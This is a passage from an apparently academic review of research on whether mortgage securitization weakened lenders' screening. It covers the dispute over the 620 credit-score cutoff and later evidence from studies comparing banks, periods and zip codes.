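Bubb and Kaufman's first reply concerned defaults, and they did not raise the problem of unequal periods. If easier sales caused lax screening, defaults should jump upward at 620 without the laws and show no jump with them. Keys and colleagues instead found no jump without the laws and a downward jump with them. The jump falls in both cases, but only a fall from positive to zero fits the theory. Closer screening above 620 would equalize default rates on the two sides, and nothing in the theory explains why lenders would become more careful above 620 than below it.

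This reply is correct, but the result also fits poorly with Bubb and Kaufman's view. If lenders followed instructions to check applicants below 620 more closely, defaults should also have jumped upward at 620 without the laws. The failure to find the national pattern in these two states may reflect the small sample, and it does not favour either explanation.

Their second reply was that the laws restricted lending directly. Georgia barred lenders from making certain high-cost loans unless the borrower had received counselling and the lender reasonably believed the borrower could repay. New Jersey's law limited late fees, lender-financed insurance and "flipping", in which a lender refinances a recent loan without a real benefit to the borrower. It also limited rising payments and growing balances on high-cost loans. One purpose of such rules was to reduce defaults. Riskier loans were more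 common above 620, so the rules could have reduced lending and defaults more on that side, even if every loan remained easy to sell.

Moody's said at the time that some of Georgia's requirements were so burdensome that they had effectively stopped lenders from making certain loans. The threat of punitive damages also gave lenders a new reason to be careful, whoever ended up owning the loan. Keys and colleagues therefore could not assume that the only change was in how easily loans could be sold.

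In the third reply, Bubb and Kaufman tested whether the laws had reduced the share of loans that lenders sold. They again used the mortgage servicers' records, comparing each state with its neighbors from six months before its law took effect to six months after the amendment. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the neighbors' change from the state's, assuming that the two would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

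In Georgia, lenders sold 98.5 percent of the loans they made while the law applied and 96.3 percent of those they made in the months before and after. The share in neighboring states was also higher in the law months, by 1.8 points, which leaves an increase of about 0.5 points attributable to the law. In New Jersey the share was 1.8 points lower during the law, but the neighbors' share was 2.0 points lower, which leaves an increase of 0.3 points that could be due to chance. Bubb and Kaufman's text reverses the two states' results, but their table supports the figures given here. Neither state had the fall in the share of loans sold that Keys and colleagues' test required.

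The table compares these results with what each theory predicts. The figures for defaults and numbers of loans come from Keys and colleagues, and those for the share of loans sold come from Bubb and Kaufman.

| Measure | Securitization theory | Origination theory | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in sold loans at 620, without the laws | Large | Large | 141 percent of the average per score |
| Jump in sold loans at 620, with the laws | Near zero | Unchanged, or smaller if the laws curbed lending | 67 percent of the average per score |
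| Jump in defaults at 620, without the laws | Positive | Positive | About zero |
| Jump in defaults at 620, with the laws | About zero | Positive, or smaller if the laws curbed risky loans | Negative |
| Effect of the laws on the share of loans sold | Fall | No change required | Georgia +0.5 points, New Jersey +0.3 points |

### Fewer loans sold, or a smaller share

Keys and colleagues counted the loans sold, while Bubb and Kaufman measured the share sold. Both could be right about the laws, because a lender that cannot sell a loan may decide not to make it. If a lender sells 95 percent of its loans and cuts its lending from 100 loans to 40, the number sold falls by 60 percent, but the share sold stays the same and the lender keeps two loans instead of five.

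Some lenders chose to lend less. NovaStar, a subprime lender, announced that it would stop doing business in New Jersey on the day the law took effect, according to National Mortgage News' *NovaStar to cease ops temporarily in NJ*. Its parent company invested in securities backed by NovaStar's loans, and the rating agencies were refusing to rate deals that included cash-out refinancings. A lender that leaves the state reduces the number of loans sold without adding to the number kept, and its departure cannot show how carefully it would have screened loans it had to keep.

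The share sold is therefore the better measure of a lender's stake in its loans, but Bubb and Kaufman calculated it for the whole market, where most loans were not the low-documentation subprime loans that Keys and colleagues had studied. If such loans made up 5 percent of the total and the share of them sold had fallen by 60 percentage points, the overall share would have fallen by 3 points, which their method would easily have detected. A fall of 10 points would have lowered the overall share by only half a point, about the size of their estimates. They also counted any sale within three years, so their figures would have missed a long delay before sale. Their results make it unlikely that lenders were left holding large numbers of unsold loans, but they do not rule out a smaller change among subprime lenders.

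The timing of the changes within each episode would allow a cleaner test, but with little data on the loans at issue. Georgia's lending restrictions stayed the same from October 1 to March 7, while the Standard & Poor's ban began only in February. Comparing loans made shortly before and after the ban could help separate the effect of loans becoming harder to sell from that of the lending rules, although some buyers had already pulled back. In New Jersey, the July 2004 amendment relaxed the lending rules but, in Fitch's view, left buyers' liability unchanged, according to National Mortgage News' *Fitch to keep criteria on NJ home loans*. Comparing loans made before and after the amendment could therefore help show the effect of the rules. At the states' usual share of the national sample, the five weeks between the start of Georgia's ban and March 7 would include only about 300 low-documentation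 loans across all scores, too few to measure a gap in defaults at 620.

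## The reply about separate markets and time to sale, 2010 to 2014

Keys and colleagues answered the first version of Bubb and Kaufman's paper in an unpublished 2010 manuscript, *620 FICO, Take II*. They argued that the securitization rate had looked flat at 620 only because Bubb and Kaufman had mixed loans meant for the GSEs with loans meant for private-label buyers. In their view, only private-label buyers preferred scores of 620 and above, and only for low-documentation loans. They also thought the securitization rate was too narrow a measure of how easily loans could be sold, because a lender still carries risk on a loan that sells slowly or that the buyer sends back.

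Two years later, Keys, Seru and Vig published an abridged version as a journal article, *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012). They used records of both sold and bank-held loans in the prime and subprime markets, and concluded that securitization had affected the screening of low-documentation subprime loans through both the securitization rate and the time a loan took to sell. Bubb and Kaufman had already replied to the manuscript in their companion paper of August 2011. Much of the disagreement was about what the mortgage servicers' records showed.

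### Two markets instead of one

Keys and colleagues sorted the servicers' records into four groups by documentation and market. According to Bubb and Kaufman, only the low-documentation private-label loans showed a jump at 620 in either the securitization rate or the default rate. Lenders sold about 72 percent of these loans just below the cutoff and about 77 percent just above it, a jump of 5.4 percentage points. The default rate rose by 7.1 points, from about 35 to about 42 percent.

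An invented example shows how mixing the markets could hide such a jump. Suppose lenders make 1,000 loans at each score, 750 for the GSEs and 250 for private-label buyers, and the GSEs buy all of theirs. If private-label buyers take 180 loans at 619 and 194 at 620, the share of private-label loans sold rises from 72 to 77.6 percent, while the share of all loans sold rises only from 93 to 94.4 percent. A lender that makes only private-label loans responds to the larger change.

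Pooling the GSE and private-label markets can shrink a rise in the securitization rate at 620 but does not easily turn it into a fall, and Bubb and Kaufman had found that the rate for all low-documentation loans fell by 0.9 points there. The GSEs had bought about 59 percent of those loans. If lenders sold every loan meant for the GSEs, and the rate for the other 41 percent rose by 5.4 points, the overall rate should have risen by about 2.2 points. To produce the observed fall, the private-label market's share of the loans would have had to jump from 41 to about 55 percent at the cutoff. Bubb and Kaufman's estimates of the jumps in lending imply a share of only about 44 percent above it. This calculation is rough, because the 59 percent covers all scores, but it suggests that pooling does not fully explain the conflict.

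Separating the markets also means deciding which one each loan kept in portfolio was meant for. Keys and colleagues did this in two ways. The simpler way was to assign every portfolio loan to the private-label market. The GSE market then contains only sold loans, so its securitization rate is 100 percent at every score and cannot jump. The other way was to use features of sold loans, such as size and credit score, to predict the probability that each portfolio loan was meant for a GSE. A loan with a 40 percent probability counted as 0.4 of a loan in the GSE market and 0.6 in the private-label market.

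The choice of method affects the estimated share of private-label loans that lenders sold. Of every 100 conforming loans to borrowers scoring 600 to 619, Bubb and Kaufman found that the GSEs owned 56 after six months, private-label securitizers owned 35, and lenders still held 9. The simpler method counts all 9 as private-label loans, so lenders sold 35 of 44, or 80 percent. If each of the 9 had a 40 percent chance of having been meant for a GSE, the share would be 87 percent.

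For scores of 620 to 640 the numbers were 61, 30 and 9, so the simpler method gives a private-label securitization rate of 77 percent, slightly lower than in the band below. These bands are wide and include full-documentation loans, so they cannot rule out a jump at 620 among low-documentation loans, but they show no sign that private-label buyers as a group were more willing to take conforming loans above 620.

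### Loans that both kinds of buyer owned

Treating the markets as separate requires that no loan a GSE might have ended up owning could have gone to a private-label securitizer instead. Bubb and Kaufman tested this with servicers' monthly records of who owned each loan. They found that 18 percent of the conforming loans made in 2003–2007 had belonged to a GSE at one time and to a private-label securitizer at another. They regarded this as a minimum, since many loans that could have gone to either buyer would only ever have belonged to one.

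Bubb and Kaufman do not explain how so many loans moved between the two markets. A loan in a private-label trust normally stays there until the borrower repays or defaults, so some of the apparent moves may be errors in the servicers' records. Other evidence of overlap does not depend on those moves. Countrywide, one of the largest subprime lenders, reported for 2005 that it had pooled some of its nonprime loans into securities guaranteed by Fannie Mae. In 2007 the GSEs' regulator reported that the GSEs bought both subprime mortgages and private-label securities backed by them.

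The overlap matters because one buyer can take what another refuses. For a lender's stake to fall at 620, it is not enough that private-label buyers like loans there better. The combined chance of sale has to rise:

V(620) + G(620) > V(619) + G(619)

Suppose private-label buyers would take 35 of every 100 loans at 620 but only 25 at 619. If the GSEs take 56 at 620 and 66 at 619, the lender keeps nine loans at each score and has the same reason to be careful. Private-label buyers would prefer loans at 620, but that preference would not affect the lender's risk.

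The two markets were therefore not strictly separate, but some lenders may still have been unable to choose between the two kinds of buyer. A GSE might never have bought a loan with a very large balance relative to income, for example. The 5.4-point estimate could still be roughly right for such loans, although the servicers' records do not identify them.

### Jumps among loans the GSEs bought

If only private-label buyers cared about 620, there should be no abrupt change at that score among loans that the GSEs bought. Keys and colleagues reported no such change for loans made in 2001–2006. Bubb and Kaufman found one in 8.3 million loans made in 2003–2007, excluding those with FHA or VA insurance.

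| Loans bought by the GSEs, 2003–2007 | Jump in number at 620 (percent) | Default rate just below 620 (percent) | Jump in default rate at 620 (points) | Jump in default rate at 660 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Low-documentation | 46 | 17.7 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Full-documentation | 60 | 20.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

About three million of these loans had no record of documentation, so the last two rows do not add up to the first. Even so, the number of full-documentation loans jumped more than the number of low-documentation loans, which is hard to reconcile with a cutoff that mattered only for low-documentation loans. Bubb and Kaufman could not reproduce the smooth pattern that Keys and colleagues had reported, even when they chose loans from 2001–2006 to match the earlier sample.

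How to interpret these jumps depends on whether the markets were separate. If they were, private-label buyers' preferences cannot explain why the number of GSE loans rose by half at 620. If lenders could sell the same loan to either buyer, a lender might have relaxed its checks at 620 because of private-label demand and then sold the loan to a GSE, so the jumps among GSE loans would not rule out private-label buyers' influence on the line. But the right measure of the lender's risk would then be the securitization rate for all buyers together, and that rate was flat. Either way, the evidence weighs against Keys and colleagues' account, provided that Bubb and Kaufman's estimates for GSE loans are correct.

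### How much the chance of sale changed

Bubb and Kaufman also took the estimates in *Take II* at face value and asked whether they were large enough to explain the defaults. Keys and colleagues had used the servicers' records and data from two subprime lenders, which they called X and Y. Bubb and Kaufman added Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil's (2010) study of one other lender. The last column below shows the points of extra default per extra point in the securitization rate.

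| Loans near 620 | Jump in securitization rate (points) | Jump in default rate (points) | Extra default per point of securitization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-documentation private-label loans, *Take II* | 5.4 | 7.1 | 1.3 |
| Lender X, *Take II* | 1.7 | 10 | 5.9 |
| Lender Y, *Take II* | 2.8 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Single lender, Jiang and colleagues | 2.7 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| Jumbo loans, Bubb and Kaufman | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

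Every figure in that column is above 1, so, like the jumbo estimate, none can hold over the whole range from keeping every loan to selling every loan. In the extreme case, Lender X sold more than 90 percent of its loans on both sides of the line, yet its default rate rose from about 12 to about 22 percent.

The argument is strong but not conclusive, because a small change in incentives can have a large effect when a lender either makes a check or skips it. Bubb and Kaufman's own model relies on this kind of choice. For the lender whose extra check costs $300 and saves $500, a rise in the securitization rate from 72 to 77.4 percent lowers the check's value to the lender from $140 to $113. As in the jumbo market, only lenders whose check cost between $113 and $140 would change their behavior. The estimates could reflect moral hazard only if many lenders were close to breaking even on the check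 at 620, and lender X would have to be even closer.

Bubb and Kaufman still thought the small jumps in the securitization rate more likely resulted from different screening than caused it, and they now had adverse selection as a second explanation. A lender that investigates applicants below 620 more closely learns more about them than it can pass on to buyers. Buyers therefore have reason to fear that it is keeping the best loans, and they buy fewer.

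Keys and colleagues had also compared lenders. Those with the largest jumps in the number of sold loans at 620 also had the largest jumps in defaults, and among lenders with above-average jumps the number of loans tripled. Both theories predict that the two jumps go together, because a lender that relaxes its checks at 620 will make more loans there and have more defaults, whatever led it to relax.

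### A month longer on the books

The second channel is the time a lender holds a loan before selling it. Suppose a lender makes two $200,000 loans on March 1 and plans to sell one at the end of March and the other at the end of April. Both borrowers lose their jobs in April and miss a payment. Investors already own the first loan, but the lender still owns the second and may have to keep it or sell it at a discount. A lender that expects to wait longer has more reason to ask about the borrower's job before lending, even if it plans to sell every loan.

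Keys, Piskorski and colleagues (2013) argued in *Mortgage Financing in the Housing Boom and Bust* that a lender has a strong incentive to screen and monitor borrowers when it cannot readily sell their loans, and that securitization made mortgages easier to sell. They expected this to affect the number of loans sold, the share sold and the speed of sale.

In *Take II*, Keys and colleagues reported that low-documentation private-label loans just above 620 sold 1.9 months sooner than those just below. Over those months, 7.1 percent of the loans fell at least 31 days behind, meaning the borrower had missed at least one payment. Bubb and Kaufman tried to reproduce the 1.9-month figure and got 0.61 months, with loans just below the line taking about 3.4 months to sell. When Bubb and Kaufman asked about the difference, Keys and colleagues replied that they had misreported the estimate and that the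 correct one was 1.1 months. If missed payments were spread evenly over time, the 7.1 percent would fall to about 4 percent.

The gap in time to sale was smaller or absent in other markets. It was 0.003 months for conforming loans made in 2003–2007, which took about two months to sell, and 0.713 months for jumbo loans, which took 3.7 months. Bubb and Kaufman calculated that only 0.63 percent of jumbo loans near the cutoff defaulted in that extra time, compared with a total default rate of 31.2 percent.

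In the example of the $500 check, that is about 2 percent of the defaults, so the longer wait would make the check worth about $10 more to a jumbo lender below 620 than above it. The 2-point jump in the jumbo securitization rate was also worth $10. Time to sale could double the difference in the lender's incentive from $10 to $20, but that is still small beside the $500 at stake.

The two sides measured delinquency differently, which accounts for part of the gap between 7.1 and 0.63 percent. Bubb and Kaufman objected that many borrowers who miss one payment later catch up, and that both sides had otherwise defined default as being about 60 days late. But the lender's incentive depends on whether a buyer would refuse a loan after one missed payment. A refusal could hurt an independent mortgage company that funded its loans with short-term credit, even if the borrower eventually repaid. Neither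 side measured how often buyers refused such loans or how large a discount they demanded.

Bubb and Kaufman also replied that if a missed payment made a loan impossible to sell, the securitization rate would already reflect this. That is right for loans that never sell, but a loan sold at a heavy discount still counts as sold, so the rate leaves out some of the lender's loss. Their other reply is more persuasive. Keys and colleagues had pointed out that a lender waiting for a sale cannot use its money elsewhere. This cost gives a lender a reason to screen harder only if screening makes the loan sell faster, and the theory of Keys and colleagues assumes that buyers cannot see screening.

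### Loans sent back

A buyer can also return a loan that breaks the seller's warranties. Keys and colleagues suggested that buyers might audit loans below 620 more closely and return more of them, which would give lenders another reason to be careful with those loans. Bubb and Kaufman noted that Keys and colleagues offered no evidence for this, and looked for loans that lenders had sold and then held again within three years.

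For conforming loans made in 2003–2007, lenders bought back about 6.3 percent just below 620 and almost the same share just above. Among full-documentation loans, the rate was 0.7 percentage points lower above 620. That fits Keys and colleagues' suggestion that the buyback rate falls there, but by their account the cutoff should not affect these loans. In the sample built to resemble Keys and colleagues' own, of low-documentation private-label loans for home purchase, the rate instead rose from about 1.0 percent just below 620 to 2.5 percent just above, according to Bubb and Kaufman's table. Their text gives a larger rise of 2.3 points.

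More buybacks above 620 could follow from more defaults there, since buyers have most reason to return loans that go bad. The number of buybacks is also a poor measure of how much lenders feared them. If fear of strict audits below 620 led lenders to check every file, there would be few bad files for buyers to return. The results rule out many more returned loans below 620, but they don't rule out that the threat of an audit influenced lenders. Freddie Mac's statement that the GSEs audited more loans just below 620 makes that threat plausible, at least for loans the GSEs bought.

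### What each side conceded by 2014

In 2012, Keys and colleagues limited their claim that securitization loosened screening to low-documentation subprime loans, and to borrower characteristics that lenders did not report to investors. Their first paper had suggested that the effect might extend to other parts of the subprime market and other securitized loans. They thought that collecting more hard information and monitoring lenders more closely could reduce moral hazard, and they urged policymakers to consider the GSE and private-label markets separately. They also relied on the securitization rate and time to sale, whereas their first paper had treated the number of loans sold as sufficient.

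In their 2013 chapter, Keys and colleagues moved closer still to Bubb and Kaufman's conclusion that large buyers could control how lenders screened. They wrote that lenders selling to the GSEs had to follow strict guidelines, and that the GSEs were large enough to impose standard practices on everyone involved. The two sides still disagreed about whether the GSEs' instructions had created a jump in defaults at 620.

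Bubb and Kaufman conceded less. They accepted that soft information may matter more for low-documentation loans, and they found some gap in time to sale among jumbo and low-documentation private-label loans, as well as the small jump in the jumbo securitization rate. They did not re-estimate the securitization rate using Keys and colleagues' division of the market, so they did not directly check the 5.4-point jump in low-documentation private-label loans. They objected that the division was invalid and the jump too small to matter.

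The two sides still disagreed about the facts on the GSE loans, the length of the delay, and what happened as the private-label market shrank. Keys and colleagues found that the jump at 620 also shrank, and was smaller for loans made from mid-2006 to mid-2007 than for those made the year before. Bubb and Kaufman found in the servicers' records that the jump in the number of loans grew slightly, from 42 to 47 percent, while the jump in defaults fell from 4.3 to 4.1 points. They reported a similarly stable pattern for low-documentation private-label loans alone.

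The conflict may come from different data, because Keys and colleagues used the LoanPerformance database of private-label loans. Bubb and Kaufman's closest equivalent to the original low-documentation sample contained about 360,000 loans, a third of the 1.08 million in LoanPerformance. Bubb and Kaufman say they asked for the code behind the estimates for GSE loans and time to sale but did not receive it. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the differences came from the choice of loans, the method or a mistake.

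The 2012 article concluded that securitization had weakened screening in one part of the market, while Bubb and Kaufman's 2014 article concluded that credit score cutoffs could not show whether it had. A correct 5.4-point jump would supply the first stage that the original paper lacked, but it would not settle the disagreement. As Bubb and Kaufman had pointed out in 2011, the exclusion restriction would still fail if lenders also checked applicants below 620 more closely because of the GSEs' instructions. For the low-documentation subprime loans in dispute, the answer depends largely on how many applications passed through software that treated scores of 619 and 620 differently, which neither side had measured.

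## Evidence that does not depend on the cutoff, from 2009 onward

From 2009, several economists looked for looser screening by comparing banks, zip codes and periods that differed in how much lenders relied on selling loans, rather than borrowers on either side of 620. Differences found this way can reflect less effort in checking applicants, more lending because buyers supply the money, or the selection of which completed loans are sold. The first two change which loans are made, while the third changes only who bears the losses.

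### Loans that are easy to sell and loans that sell

Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014), in *Securitization and Loan Performance*, followed 721,767 loans that one national mortgage bank funded between January 2004 and February 2008. The bank sold 89 percent of them, mostly to private buyers. Its records cover both the loans it kept and those it sold, and include nearly all the information it recorded about each borrower.

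Two of the results seem to conflict. Loans that looked easier to sell when the bank made them went bad more often, but the loans it actually sold went bad less often than the ones it kept. Of the sold loans, 28.2 percent fell at least 60 days behind, compared with 32.9 percent of the kept loans.

Easy-to-sell loans can go bad more often than hard-to-sell ones even when sold loans go bad less often than kept ones, because buyers choose after the bank has lent. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans that are easy to sell and 1,000 that are hard to sell. It checks the easy ones less carefully, so 300 of them go bad, against 240 of the hard ones. Buyers take 900 of the easy loans and 800 of the hard ones. If they chose at random, 27.2 percent of the sold loans would go bad, against 26 percent of the kept ones, because a larger share of the sold loans are easy-to-sell ones. But buyers choose a month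 or two after the loans are made, when some borrowers have already missed a payment. If their choices leave the bank with 40 bad loans among the 100 easy ones it keeps and 64 among the 200 hard ones, 25.6 percent of the sold loans go bad, against 34.7 percent of the kept ones, even though the easy-to-sell loans are still the worse group.

The evidence that the bank was careless before the sale still comes from credit score cutoffs. There, Jiang and colleagues found the jumps that Bubb and Kaufman discussed, of 2.7 percentage points in the chance of sale and 5.6 points in delinquency. After adjusting for the recorded features of borrowers and loans, Jiang and colleagues put the jump in delinquency at 4.5 points and concluded that weaker screening was the only plausible explanation.

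That conclusion is too strong. The bank made 6,213 loans at 620 and only 529 at 619, and the share of low-documentation loans rose by 28 percentage points between scores of 618–619 and 620–621. According to the paper, some of the bank's products often required a score of at least 620. Borrowers on either side of the cutoff therefore faced different product rules as well as different levels of checking. The bank also followed the guidelines in Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's software for its conforming loans, so Bubb and Kaufman's objection applies to those loans too.

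The comparison of sold and kept loans doesn't need the cutoff. To make it fairer, Jiang and colleagues estimated two equations together:

Delinquent if Xβ + ε > 0

Sold if Zγ + η > 0

X is what the bank knew when it made the loan, and Z is what buyers could see when they considered it. The terms ε and η are what those facts leave unexplained, and ρ is the correlation between them. The correlation would be positive if the bank used private knowledge to sell its worse loans, and negative if buyers had better information. It was between −0.04 and −0.05 for loans the bank made directly, and between −0.10 and −0.11 for loans that came through brokers, whom the bank knew less about.

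Buyers seem to have had better information mainly because they decided later. Some borrowers fell behind within six months, before a buyer had taken the loan or soon enough for the buyer to return it. Accounting for these early delinquencies removed the correlation for the bank's own loans and more than halved the effect for brokered ones. Buyers also avoided places where house prices had fallen since the bank made the loan, and a fall of 10 percentage points cut the chance of sale by about 5 points. Once the equations included local house prices, no correlation remained in any group. Loans made in 2004 and 2005 gave similar results, so the 2007 collapse does not explain the pattern.

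This half of the study assumes that the bank tried to sell nearly all its loans, so that the ones it kept were those buyers refused. The bank's practice supports this assumption, although it sometimes chose to keep loans to its existing customers. The evidence on sale prices is a bigger weakness. Buyers who took the better loans may have paid more for them, and the study relies only on bank officials' word that the bank did not cut prices to sell weak loans. The bank was also unusual in that about 90 percent of its loans came through brokers, compared with about 60 percent nationally.

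Jiang and colleagues concluded that the bank's carelessness hurt the bank more than its buyers. The loans it kept did become delinquent at a higher rate than the loans it sold, but it sold so many that they made up about 87 percent of the delinquent loans.

Other comparisons of sold and kept loans have produced mixed results. Ronel Elul, in *Securitization and Mortgage Default* (2009), found that prime loans in private-label pools did worse than similar loans outside them. Agarwal, Chang and Yavas, in *Adverse Selection in Mortgage Securitization* (2012), found that lenders in the prime market sold loans with low default risk and kept riskier ones in exchange for a lower risk of early repayment. Both studies rely on recorded facts to make sold and kept loans comparable. Neither comparison alone can measure screening effort, because the prospect of a sale also affects the loans that lenders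 keep.

### Banks caught with unsold loans in 2007

*Originate-to-Distribute Model and the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (Purnanandam 2010, published in the Review of Financial Studies in 2011) uses the 2007 freeze in the market for selling mortgages to examine the loans that banks had made to sell. Selling a mortgage can take two or three quarters, so when the market froze, these banks were left holding loans they had never meant to keep. If those loans were worse than the ones other banks had made to keep, defaults should have risen faster at the banks that relied most on selling.

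American banks began reporting the mortgages they made for resale in the third quarter of 2006. For each bank, Purnanandam divided that amount by the mortgages on its books and averaged the ratio over the three quarters before the freeze. The test then compared each bank with itself before and after the first quarter of 2007:

default rate = bank's own level + β₁ after + β₂ (after × reliance on selling) + β₃ (after × mortgage share) + controls + error

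The coefficient β₂ measures how much more defaults rose at banks that had relied more on selling. The term with the mortgage share, mortgages as a fraction of the bank's assets, keeps β₂ from picking up problems common to banks with many mortgages. After the freeze, a bank with one standard deviation more reliance on selling had a default rate about 11 percent higher, relative to the average.

Banks that sold more loans may also have served riskier customers. To account for this, Purnanandam paired each of 180 heavy sellers with a light seller of similar size that lent mainly in the same state, to borrowers with similar incomes and loan-to-income ratios. In these pairs, a one-standard-deviation increase in reliance on selling was associated with a default rate 0.45 percentage points higher, about a third of the typical rate. Purnanandam also estimated the loans each bank was stuck with by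 subtracting the loans it later sold from those it had made for sale. This measure explained most of the effect on losses.

That last result fits the theory, but the weakest assumption behind that reading is that the stuck loans were a representative sample of the loans the bank had made. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest they were not. Buyers took the better loans and returned loans that defaulted early, so a bank's unsold loans could be bad even if it had screened every applicant well.

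The age of the loans adds to the problem. Suppose two banks check applicants with equal care, and at both banks 1 percent of older loans and 5 percent of recent ones are in default. The first bank has 950 older loans and 50 recent ones, so 1.2 percent of its loans are in default. The second has 1,000 older loans and still holds 300 recent ones it had meant to sell, so its rate is 1.9 percent. Matching the borrowers each bank served in 2006 does not remove this difference, because it comes from the loans each bank still held. The matching also used income and loan size but not credit scores or down payments.

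Another of Purnanandam's tests avoids these problems because it uses loans made before the freeze. A bank that investigates its applicants learns things the application form does not show, so it should charge different rates to people who look alike on paper. Banks that relied heavily on selling loans charged a narrower range of rates. This is better evidence of reduced screening effort than the rise in defaults, although adopting a standard price list could also have narrowed a bank's rates.

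The effect on defaults was stronger at banks with little capital, and it appeared mainly at banks that relied less on demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time. Purnanandam inferred that owners with little to lose took more risks, and that the threat of withdrawals made banks with more demand deposits more careful. If so, some of the defaults resulted from how banks financed themselves, and a bank with ample capital might have sold just as many loans with fewer defaults.

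### Default models that stopped working

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) also interpret uniform interest rates as a sign that lenders made little effort to learn about borrowers. Their paper, *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, is an early draft of an article published in 2015. They studied securitized subprime loans made from 1997 to 2006, when lenders sold a growing share of their subprime loans.

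Their theory depends on what investors can pay for. In an invented example, a lender has 100 applicants with the same credit score, each wanting to borrow $100. Ninety-five will repay $110 and five will repay nothing. For $1 per applicant, the lender can check who will repay. If it keeps the loans, it earns $450 without checking and $850 with checking, so it checks.

Suppose the lender sells the loans to investors who pay $110 for each one because they believe it has checked. It earns $850 if it checks and sells 95 loans, but $1,000 if it skips the check and sells all 100. Investors expect this and offer only $104.50, the average value of an unchecked loan. At that price the lender earns $450 if it doesn't check and about $328 if it does. The lender therefore doesn't check, even though the investors haven't been fooled, and the $400 that checking would have gained is lost.

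Two predictions follow. Interest rates should depend more on hard information, because lenders have no other information to base them on. And a formula that linked hard information to defaults in the earlier period should predict too few defaults later, because lenders no longer turn away the bad risks that hard information does not reveal. This breakdown is an example of the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's 1976 warning that statistical relationships change when people respond to new conditions.

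The data fit both predictions. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios accounted for 3 percent of the variation in interest rates on new loans in 1997 and almost 50 percent by 2006. Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans made in 1997–2000 and applied it to loans made from 2001 onward. The model underpredicted defaults, and its errors grew as securitization grew. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small down payments, about whom a loan officer had the most to learn, and smaller for full-documentation loans.

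A placebo test supports their reading. They fitted a model to some of the low-documentation loans from the early period and used it to predict defaults on loans made in 1999 and 2000, before securitization had grown much. The errors averaged about zero, so the model was not simply bad at forecasting.

House prices are the most obvious alternative explanation for the model's errors. To test it, Rajan and colleagues kept updating the model as new loans came in and added the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan, which no lender could have known. About half of the error remained. The model also underpredicted defaults on loans made in 2001–2004, while prices were still rising.

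Still, the study compares periods, and every loan in the data had been sold, so there are no kept loans to show what would have happened otherwise. Other changes in lending over the same decade, such as the spread of underwriting software, could have tied interest rates to scores even at lenders that checked borrowers carefully. Borrowers with small down payments are also the first to owe more than their houses are worth when prices fall, and statewide averages miss local falls. A housing slump would therefore produce a pattern of errors close to the one the theory predicts.

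Other figures raise doubts about the earlier years of the boom. In *The Role of the Securitization Process in the Expansion of Subprime Credit*, Nadauld and Sherlund (2009) found that the share of subprime loans in foreclosure by the end of the year after the deal fell from 8.9 percent for deals made in 2000 to 4.0 percent for those made in 2004. A model fitted to the 1990s could have predicted too few defaults in those years only if it predicted an even steeper fall. That is possible because credit scores rose, but loan-to-value ratios rose too. The two samples also differ, and the 2000 figure covers only 16 deals.

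At the bank that Jiang and colleagues studied, low-documentation loans did not default much more often than full-documentation loans until 2007. If lenders had stopped investigating these borrowers years earlier, rising house prices must have hidden the effect on defaults. Weak screening might have cost investors little if house prices had not fallen, so it is hard to separate the effects of weak screening and falling prices on later defaults.

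### Buyers' demand and the growth of subprime lending

Nadauld and Sherlund asked whether demand from the buyers of lenders' loans led lenders to make more of them. This is hard to test because growing local demand for mortgages would increase both lending and loan sales. In the published version of their work, *The impact of securitization on the expansion of subprime credit* (2013), they therefore looked for buyers whose demand had grown for reasons unrelated to local mortgage demand.

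They chose the five largest independent investment banks: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. These banks' share of new subprime deals rose from 32 percent in 2003 to 48 percent in 2005. One possible reason was an April 2004 Securities and Exchange Commission rule that let the five use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. The commission expected the rule to cut their capital deductions by about 40 percent. The five also borrowed heavily in short-term markets that accepted mortgage securities as collateral, and they wanted to lead in structuring subprime deals.

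For each zip code, the researchers calculated

excess demand = growth in loans securitized by the five − growth in loans securitized by all other banks

A local boom in borrowing should raise both terms and cancel out, so what remains should reflect the five banks' own reasons for buying. Lenders made 2.5 to 6.5 percent more subprime loans per housing unit in zip codes where excess demand was one standard deviation higher. In a place with five subprime loans per hundred households, that is at most about a third of a loan more per hundred households.

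The effect is small partly because the method captures only the extra buying by five banks, not the growth in buying by all banks together. The total effect of securitization on lending could therefore be much larger. The measure is also noisy. The published growth figures appear to be logarithms, and the medians for 2003–2005 match a tripling of loans for the five banks and a 50% increase for the others. Such simple ratios suggest that many zip codes had only a handful of loans from each group.

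Loans in the zip codes with more excess demand also performed worse. A one standard deviation increase in excess demand raised the share of 2005 loans that ever fell 90 days behind by 0.8 percentage points, relative to loans made in 2003, and the share that went into foreclosure by 0.4 points. Lenders need not have become careless for this to happen. If lending grew by 6.5 percent and the additional borrowers fell 90 days behind at a rate 13 points higher than the rest, they would account for the whole rise in delinquency.

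To separate screening effort from lending volume, Nadauld and Sherlund looked at interest rates and paperwork. In areas with more excess demand, rates followed hard information more closely, and lenders made more loans with little or no documentation. The range of rates also narrowed most where average credit was poor. The extra low-documentation lending is the most direct sign of less screening. The interest rate results are open to the same objection that standard pricing could have spread for other reasons.

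The method's weakest assumption is that the five banks did not pick zip codes for reasons connected with borrowers there. The 2009 working paper casts some doubt on this, because it found that after the capital rule the five increased their buying most where house prices had risen fastest and loans were largest relative to house values. Rating agencies gave better ratings to pools from places with rising prices, which made loans there attractive to package. The 2013 article adjusts for past price growth and for how easily each area could build new houses. It also reports that the five banks' buying grew more slowly in one state after Standard & Poor's raised the cost of securitizing loans made there. Evidence from one state is weak, but it suggests that conditions in the securities market affected what the banks bought.

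The working paper also produced a much larger estimate, which deserves less weight. It used the five banks' growing market share to predict the percentage of loans that lenders sold, then related that percentage to lending. A ten-point rise in the percentage sold appeared to increase subprime lending by 70 percent. But a 10 percent gain in the banks' market share raised the percentage sold by only about 0.14 points, so even the median gain, 55 percent, would raise it by less than a point. The 70 percent estimate therefore assumes a rise more than ten times larger than the median gain would produce.

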